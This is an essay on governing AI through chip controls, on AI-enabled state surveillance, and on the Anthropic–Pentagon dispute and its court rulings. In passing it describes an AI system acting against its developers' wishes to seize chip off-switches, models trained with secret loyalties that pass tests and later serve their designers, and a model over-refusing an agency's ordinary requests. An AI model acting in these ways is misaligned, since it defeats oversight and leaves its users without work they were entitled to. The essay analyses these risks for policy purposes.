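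A 2023 US reporting rule applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 300 trillion useful operations a second. A single chip would need more than 10,000 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need 39 days. Newer chips are faster, but a training run this large still cannot be done at home.

Hardware rules can't cover every dangerous model. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the computing power set by that threshold, and a later model of the same kind might help someone design a pathogen. Running a finished model also takes much less hardware than training it.

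### Reports and identity checks

The 2023 rule was part of an order by President Biden that also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses a lower training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and developers of models above it must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

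A government can learn from such reports who is building the strongest models and how much hardware they have. It could then demand safety tests or delay a release. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American and European rules both relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Developers can also stay under a threshold by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. An official could abuse the reports by leaking a company's plans to a favoured competitor, or by overwhelming a company with questions because its owner had criticised the president.

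A company without its own data centre rents chips from a cloud provider, which already records each customer's chip use for billing. Identity checks would also record who owns the customer and what the computing is for, and the government could order the provider to cut the customer off. US rules have moved in this direction. Since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries such as China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An operator may also need a licence to start serving a Chinese company with chips it already has.

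A customer can evade identity checks by spreading its work over several providers. Providers could counter this by pooling their records, but the state would then have a single list of who rents computing power and why. If the threshold for inclusion were low, the list would cover newspapers, universities and campaign groups, and the government could cut off any it disliked. Sastry and colleagues would check only direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which no consumer could afford.

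### Chips that report their location

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules. Inspectors can visit a foreign data centre and read the serial numbers, but this doesn't always work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

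A chip can also help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key and sends back. No signal can travel more than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run.

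The method reveals nothing about chips that are still in a lorry or a warehouse. Smugglers can delay the replies to hide where a chip is, or use fast private cables to make it seem closer to a server than it is. A slow reply therefore proves little, and some honest owners with bad connections will come under suspicion.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location or inventory check for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker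 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

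Three days later, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Supporters of Section 702 want to attach its renewal to the same bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December, so the tracking rules were not yet law.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be location signals or just "periodic" audits. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or smugglers can prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports the objection.

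A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. If a chip has moved, the government can investigate the exporter and stop further sales. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards. Ansari describes one possibility, a chip that stops working when its location can't be verified, which Congress could gradually come to require.

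Location data are sensitive because they would help anyone planning sabotage or an air strike. Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026)), so an American company will hold a partial map of other countries' AI data centres. Foreign governments have some reason to worry about this, because American and British bombs hit organisations that UN inspectors had been investigating in Iraq.

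### Licences and off-switches

An *export licence* is a government's permission to sell particular goods abroad. Requiring one lets the state block a sale or attach conditions, including conditions unrelated to safety. When the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the president wrote that 25% would go to the United States. A power that Congress granted for national security had also become a way to raise money, though one can defend this as good bargaining.

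Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill to limit the president's discretion over chip exports. The bill, now called the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block an export licence through a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, so this would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted. The latest version, which is also in the defence package, would restrain him more because it aims to ban sales of a more advanced generation of chips to China for at least 18 months.

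Engineers have also proposed *operating licences*, which a chip would need to keep working after it is sold. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. In another, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip would each need regular cryptographic permission, and the chip would fail if the permission stopped.

A state able to disable AI chips remotely could switch off chips that a foreign bank or hospital had owned for years, perhaps to win a trade dispute. Sastry and colleagues add that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might gain control of the mechanism. They think remote disabling may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

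Some supporters of hardware controls see much less danger in systems that only check how people use chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such a system can't restrict anything by itself, so it adds little to a government's ability to abuse its power. This is mostly right, although a government that knows who owns each data centre can still use the police to impose restrictions.

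### An inspection that reveals one fact

Structured transparency would limit what the inspector learns. *The future of surveillance* (Garfinkel, 2018) uses the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, but a perfect dog would bark only at a bomb. The bag's owner can also hear the dog, so the officer can't easily lie about whether it barked. Garfinkel thought states could similarly check compliance with arms agreements without exposing their military secrets.

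Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and an American inspector wants to check a run in Shanghai. One method would use the sealed processors that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes:

1. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor, which counts the chip's operations. If anyone opens the case, the processor destroys its secret keys.
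2. At the end of the run, the processors add up their counts and sign a statement that the total was below 10²⁷.
3. The inspector checks the signature, which shows that the statement came from genuine processors and that nobody has changed it.

The inspector learns that the run stayed under the limit. The model, the data and even the exact total remain with the developer.

The statement covers only the chips that took part, so the developer could do the rest of the training on undeclared chips. Inspectors would still need a register of chips and a way to look for secret data centres. China and the United States would also both have to trust the sealed processors. Each might suspect that processors made by the other country's companies gave a false count or had a hidden function, like the antennas in the UN's camera relays. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted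 suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

Measuring a data centre's electricity use from outside would not require trusting the chips, but it is much less precise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, took measurements on an older Nvidia chip and calculated how much work a cheating operator could hide. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out secret computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. They also found a way to schedule work that would hide at least 41%. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6%, but inspectors would see more of the work by rerunning it.

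Another proposal would put a monitoring device on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device would be built so that both sides could trust its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design, which does not address undeclared chips.

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they were to use:

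| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, cloud billing records, on-site inspections, rough estimates from power use |
| Needs engineering, but no basic research | Location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips |
| Needs research | Secure counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

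Location checks have developed faster than some experts expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that they were two to four years away, but Nvidia made its software for them generally available in May 2026. Secure counting will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

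*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through chips is persuading countries and companies to adopt the technology, not inventing it. That seems true of location checks, which Nvidia could apparently have introduced earlier. The argument is less convincing for off-switches. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) agrees with Ansari that enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs anyone could build.

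### Thresholds, expiry dates and shared keys

A high computing threshold is the simplest protection for the public, because the state then monitors only a few very large companies. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four would ban training runs above a stated limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One of them would also regulate clusters of 16 H100s, which a university department might own.

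Thresholds may have to fall as AI improves. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²³ in ten years. At constant prices, a $100 million training run would then cost about $100,000. A government that still wanted to control that ability would have to watch thousands of laboratories. Developers can also train a model on separate computers linked by ordinary internet connections, and start-ups have already trained fairly small models this way on several continents. A critic commenting on the blog post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* expects monitoring to become more invasive if this method succeeds, and doubts that governments would choose the version that protects privacy.

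Sastry and colleagues answer that the best models will probably still need the most computing power, so rules could cover only those models and leave older abilities unregulated. They propose using the strongest AI systems to build defences against what smaller ones can do. This would keep the monitoring narrow, but only if the defences are ready in time. Otherwise governments may want to restrict AI research itself, which would again mean watching people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions and acknowledges that someone could misuse the methods.

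Expiry dates are less useful for a power that manufacturers have built into hardware. Congress could let a law on off-switches lapse, but the switches would still be in the chips, and a later government would need only a new law or decree to use them. Designers could instead make chips work normally if nobody renewed the system by a set date. The designs that Ansari describes stop the chip when its permission runs out, which makes sense because smugglers could otherwise hide the chips and wait for the restrictions to expire. A law can still require regular votes on who may issue permissions, and Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review every threshold at least once a year.

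Several governments could also share control of the chips, much as some nuclear weapons cannot be armed unless more than one person authorises it. The number of governments that must give permission determines which danger this protects against. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a chip works with permission from any one of them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests, they could shut a company down only if all five agreed, but a single reckless government could approve a dangerous training run. If every run needed permission from all five, one government could block a competitor's research out of spite. Requiring any three of the keys, as in the Panopticon example, would be a compromise.

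The key-holders would also need some information about each run to judge it, and each additional government given that information could leak a company's secrets. Limiting these controls to specialised AI chips, and forbidding them in phones and personal computers, would at least keep disputes between governments from affecting people's private devices.

### One state-led project or several developers

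Some people would go beyond regulating developers and put the most advanced AI work into one project run by a government or a group of governments. Sastry and colleagues include a joint "megaproject" among the possible uses of control over computing power, though they disagree about which of these uses are desirable.

The main argument for a single project is that competition makes developers rush. A company that stops to test a model may lose its lead. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model too early, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. A single project with the same 20% chance would be much safer, and without rivals its managers would be under less pressure to rush. It would also be easier to guard against theft.

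But the same calculation applies to abuse of power. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's leaders would use advanced AI to seize control of a country. With one project, there is a 20% chance that everyone with access to the strongest AI answers to such people. With five projects, the chance that such people lead all of them is 0.03%, and any project with other leaders could resist. This protection disappears if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which a race might make more likely.

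A national project might not end the race either. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. The programme was meant to win a race, and China could respond with its own. Distrust has created competitors before. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started their companies partly because they feared what others would do with advanced AI. A joint US-Chinese project would reduce racing the most, but it would also leave the fewest outsiders able to object to how it used its AI.

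Another drawback of a state-led project is that the government would be inspecting itself. A private developer can challenge a regulator in court, and its employees can leave for a competitor and, within limits, talk to journalists. A government would probably classify the work, and judges and legislators would depend on the project's own account of what it was doing, as they did with the NSA. Placing several developers under one enforceable limit on the largest training runs would avoid this problem and still slow the race. But nobody can yet build the secure counting that such a limit needs, so for now a government that wanted to slow its own developers would have to rely on inspections and the developers' own reports.

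### What binds the regulator?

Some American states have passed laws requiring developers to report on their safety work, without monitoring chips. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law is also due to start in 2027. It will be the first to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

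Debate over these laws has focused mostly on what companies must disclose, and much less on what officials may do with the information or who would notice if they misused it.

California's law contains some limits. The attorney general has to sue a company to make it pay a fine, so a judge decides whether it broke the law. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, which must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. But the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public may therefore learn how many incidents there were without learning whether officials pursued one company and ignored the same fault in another.

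A large AI company is in a much better position than Maria to resist abuse. It knows when a regulator is asking questions, and it can afford lawyers. The greater risk may be that regulators and developers become too friendly. An official who hopes to work for a developer might overlook its failures, and the developer would not complain. Court review does not help here, because neither side would bring a case.

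Sastry and colleagues recommend several checks on whoever regulates computing power, including an inspector general inside the agency, protection for whistleblowers, public reports, and legal limits on the information officials may demand. The most useful additions to the state laws would be an inspector who can read the incident reports and the agency's response to each, and a ban on passing the reports to other agencies for unrelated purposes. Neither would need new technology or reveal a company's secrets to the public.

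These laws give officials too little power for abuse to do much harm now. But the offices that collect incident reports today would be obvious candidates to issue licences for training runs later, and rules for them will be easier to agree on before they have that power. An opportunity to do this may come soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster than Congress after the Democratic victories of November. In Congress, the draft FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum for developers' safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. It could also set minimum rules for regulators.

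## AI-assisted surveillance and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments are also customers of the AI developers they may want to monitor. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by blacklisting the company. The dispute over surveillance matters because the need for people to read what the state collects has long limited surveillance in practice, and AI weakens that limit.

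### How many people it takes to watch a country

In 1989, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 189,000 informants. That was one employee for every 180 of the country's approximately 16.4 million inhabitants. Officers steamed open letters, listened to tapes and typed reports, and their archive fills 111 kilometres of shelves. Even so, the Stasi could follow only a minority of East Germans closely.

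Suppose a state recorded everything its citizens said and wrote, and this came to 16,000 words per person per day. An employee reading 250 words a minute would need 64 minutes for each person, and could cover seven or eight people in an eight-hour day. East Germany would have needed about 2.2 million such employees, working every day of the year. If an AI model cost $1 per 750,000 words, roughly the price of some small models, the same reading would cost 2 cents per person per day, or about $130 million a year for the whole country.

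This leaves out the cost of collecting the words, but phones, cameras and websites already collect a great deal. Older software could search these records for a name or keyword, and newer models can also interpret them. If Maria tells a friend that she will "bring the cake on Saturday", a model can compare the message with her location, her purchases and her friends' plans, and guess whether she means a birthday or a demonstration. The guess may be wrong, but an official who receives a thousand of them a day has no time to check them. Maria can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know about it.

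The best-documented system of this kind is in Xinjiang, in western China, where police software combines checkpoint records, phone data and reports from officials. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called training centres, and held another 706 on criminal grounds. The software helped to choose whom to detain, but the state still needed many people to carry out the detentions, and Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017.

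American agencies use AI on a smaller scale. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps select people for deportation and track who has left. That spring, State Department officials said they were using AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas. Governments have long checked visa holders, but they could not have read so many people's posts without software.

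### Geofence warrants and purchased data

The Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision required a warrant for a phone company's location records covering at least seven days, but did not settle whether shorter periods also require one. The court went further on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a *geofence warrant*. Such a warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time.

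In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google returned records for 19 accounts, without names. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that the police could then follow some of those phones for two hours, even outside that radius, and ask for the names of a few users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom they arrested.

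The justices held that the police carried out a search when they obtained this data. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that this extends *Carpenter* to a few hours of records. Police will therefore generally need a warrant, according to Bomboy's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (2026). The court did not decide whether the warrant in this case was valid. It left that question to the appeals court, which has to consider whether a robbery can justify searching the records of everyone who was nearby.

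Google has since moved location histories from its own servers to users' phones, so it can no longer answer such requests. The change protects people more reliably than a warrant rule, but only from requests to Google.

In both cases the police used a legal order to get the data. *Chatrie* makes it harder to defend the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that buying such data from a broker needs no warrant. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that people can reasonably expect records of their phone's location to stay private. If so, it shouldn't matter whether the police paid for the records or demanded them. The government can reply that nobody expects privacy in something any company can buy, and the Court has not settled whether such purchases require a warrant.

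Congress could settle whether agencies may buy data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban such purchases. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own police. Opponents of these bills object that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy what the police could not. That is a good reason to restrict data brokers as well, but police purchases still need their own limits because police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people.

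A government agency may be able to buy location data on millions of Americans and use an AI model to describe each person's habits, religion and friends without a judge's approval. This possibility is why Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the word "lawful".

### The two restrictions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Claude's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

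In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide what the military could do within the law.

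On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label Congress had created mainly for foreign saboteurs, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

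Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designations, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

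### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the wider bans in March, then struck them down on 27 August.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's memo had warned of hidden backdoors, but the government conceded in court that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier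 but objected to the much broader penalties.

Anthropic challenged the second designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

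This designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the reason. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

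There was some evidence for that fear, though not much. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also said that someone at Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The majority treated this as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, but Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

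Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and thought it covered only deception or subversion. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor could have to choose between accepting the secretary's terms and being labelled a security threat. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider that says it will cut off customers who don't pay would now be a supply-chain risk too.

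The two courts could reach different results because they applied different laws. But they also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term, and pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years.

Both explanations can be partly right. The rejected term is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's statements to the press as a source of risk.

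The appeals ruling also weakens a procedural safeguard. The 2018 law normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but the majority excused the Pentagon's failure to do this as harmless (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority reasoned that a hearing would not have changed the secretary's decision, as quoted in Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On this reasoning, the right to respond protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind.

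Anthropic filed the petition on 13 October, asking all the court's active judges to reconsider the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government urged them on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision by early December, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

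### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to the company's published account, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI runs them on its own cloud with its own safety filters. After critics said that the contract added little to existing law, OpenAI negotiated a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data.

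In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. OpenAI's clause on purchased data does go beyond current law, which makes it similar to one of the limits Anthropic wanted. But the clause covers only deliberate tracking, so an agency could argue that information it gathers on Americans while looking for someone else doesn't count.

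Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. Google did too, according to press reports in April 2026. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto a lawful operation.

The Pentagon thus accepted written limits on surveillance from at least one of Anthropic's competitors, which makes it harder to believe that such limits are intolerable in themselves. The Pentagon could reply that these companies let the government make the final decision on lawful uses.

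### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of essential AI creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can't replace Amodei as they can a president who misuses the army. A different executive might also have worse reasons for refusing. In 2022 Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian naval attack, a decision with military consequences that no elected official had made.

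The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts a supplier can simply stop buying from it (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). This is right about most refusals, because a company that declines to sell a product doesn't have a veto as long as others will sell something similar.

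A company would have something closer to a veto if it could say no in the middle of an operation. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the Pentagon could phone to request an exception to one of the company's restrictions. If so, it was a bad idea, because an executive without access to the intelligence would have had to make a military decision in minutes. The two sides could have avoided this problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance.

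A company's refusal to assist with surveillance is usually legitimate because it withholds only that company's own help, but this also makes it a weak safeguard. When the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records without a court order, the phone company Qwest refused to help because its lawyers doubted that this was legal, but several larger companies reportedly complied. Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. Its former chief executive later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, although he was fighting an insider-trading conviction at the time and no court confirmed the claim.

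Anthropic's restriction on surveillance would also have been hard to enforce. The company can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it would have learned of a violation only from the Pentagon or a leak. Training the model to refuse such requests would solve this problem, but it would also make the Pentagon's complaint about reliability more convincing, because any restriction that binds the military also makes it less certain that the system will obey.

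The refusal was still useful because it made the question public. Few people outside the government would otherwise have known that the Pentagon wanted AI contracts with no limits beyond existing law, or had reason to notice how little that law covers purchased data. Blacklisting could make such disputes rarer, because a company that might refuse on principle if it expected to lose one contract is more likely to give in quietly if it could lose every customer with a defence contract.

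### When rulers no longer need people

A supplier's refusal would matter more if AI began to replace the people who can refuse orders today. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces, including the Stasi, let them pass. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

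In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A person who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make their cooperation unnecessary:

- A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him.
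- People at an AI company could build in a *secret loyalty*, so that a system passes its tests but later serves whoever designed it.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and use it to gain power.

The second danger is a good reason not to rely on companies to protect the public, because an executive who can train a model to refuse illegal surveillance could also train it to serve him.

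The argument assumes AI much more capable than people, and machines that can do the physical work. Software can't yet make arrests, and Xinjiang's experience suggests that a state with good software may still hire more police. Replacing an army would take years and require purchases that legislators and officers could see, and the soldiers might object while they were still armed.

Most of the Stasi's work was reading, listening, filing and writing reports, which AI can increasingly do. A ruler might therefore be able to automate the search for opponents long before he could automate the physical work of arresting them. He would also need fewer police if he knew exactly whom to arrest.

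However, relying on officials to refuse orders has often failed. FBI agents did not stop COINTELPRO in the 15 years it ran. Both COINTELPRO and the NSA's phone-records programme became public because they left documents that somebody could take. People inside an institution are useful as witnesses even when nobody refuses an order.

Suppose each person who knows about an illegal programme has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, that chance is about 90%. Fewer people would mean fewer potential witnesses even if the real odds differ from these. Officials don't act independently, since they share the same bosses and fears, and the long life of COINTELPRO suggests that the true chance per person is often far below 1%.

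### Law-following AI, logs and procurement rules

One remedy is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to adopt rules requiring this, and to have outsiders test the systems for secret loyalties. An AI system might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. Such refusals would help most with obvious crimes, such as firing on a peaceful protest or ignoring a court order.

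An AI system that followed the law would help less with surveillance, where the law itself is often the problem. The surveillance court had approved the phone-records programme, so a system that deferred to court orders would have run the searches. It would also analyse purchased location data as long as no law forbade it. Viktor Orbán could have changed its behaviour by decree. An official could also lie to it, for example by saying that a judge had signed a warrant, unless it could check with the court directly.

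Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier whose model refuses illegal orders could also in principle count as a supply-chain risk, because training a model to refuse tasks would be manipulation regardless of motive. A court might find it unreasonable to exclude a company on those grounds, but the majority's definition doesn't clearly prevent the exclusion.

Logs would address the loss of witnesses, because an AI system can record every instruction it receives and who gave it. No agency could do that for conversations between officials. The Pentagon's version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Giving suppliers access would reveal military secrets to private companies. It would be better for an inspector general or a congressional committee to read the logs, as long as the agency can't edit them or switch off logging.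 The FBI's filter tool, which left no proper record of searches for Americans, shows why Congress would need to define what the logs must include.

Congress could also decide what the government may buy AI to do. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human authorisation. The department has its own policy on human judgement in the use of force, but it can change that policy at any time. A statute would bind government customers equally, whichever company supplied the AI, and would answer the objection that Anthropic had no democratic authority to set the limit.

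Defining mass surveillance would be the hard part. A ban on monitoring Americans "without lawful authority" would have the same weakness as "all lawful uses". A more useful law would require a warrant for purchased location data and a separate court order before an agency could use AI to compile profiles of Americans who are not suspects. It would also need a penalty or a right to sue, since an agency that breaks the rule in secret won't report itself.

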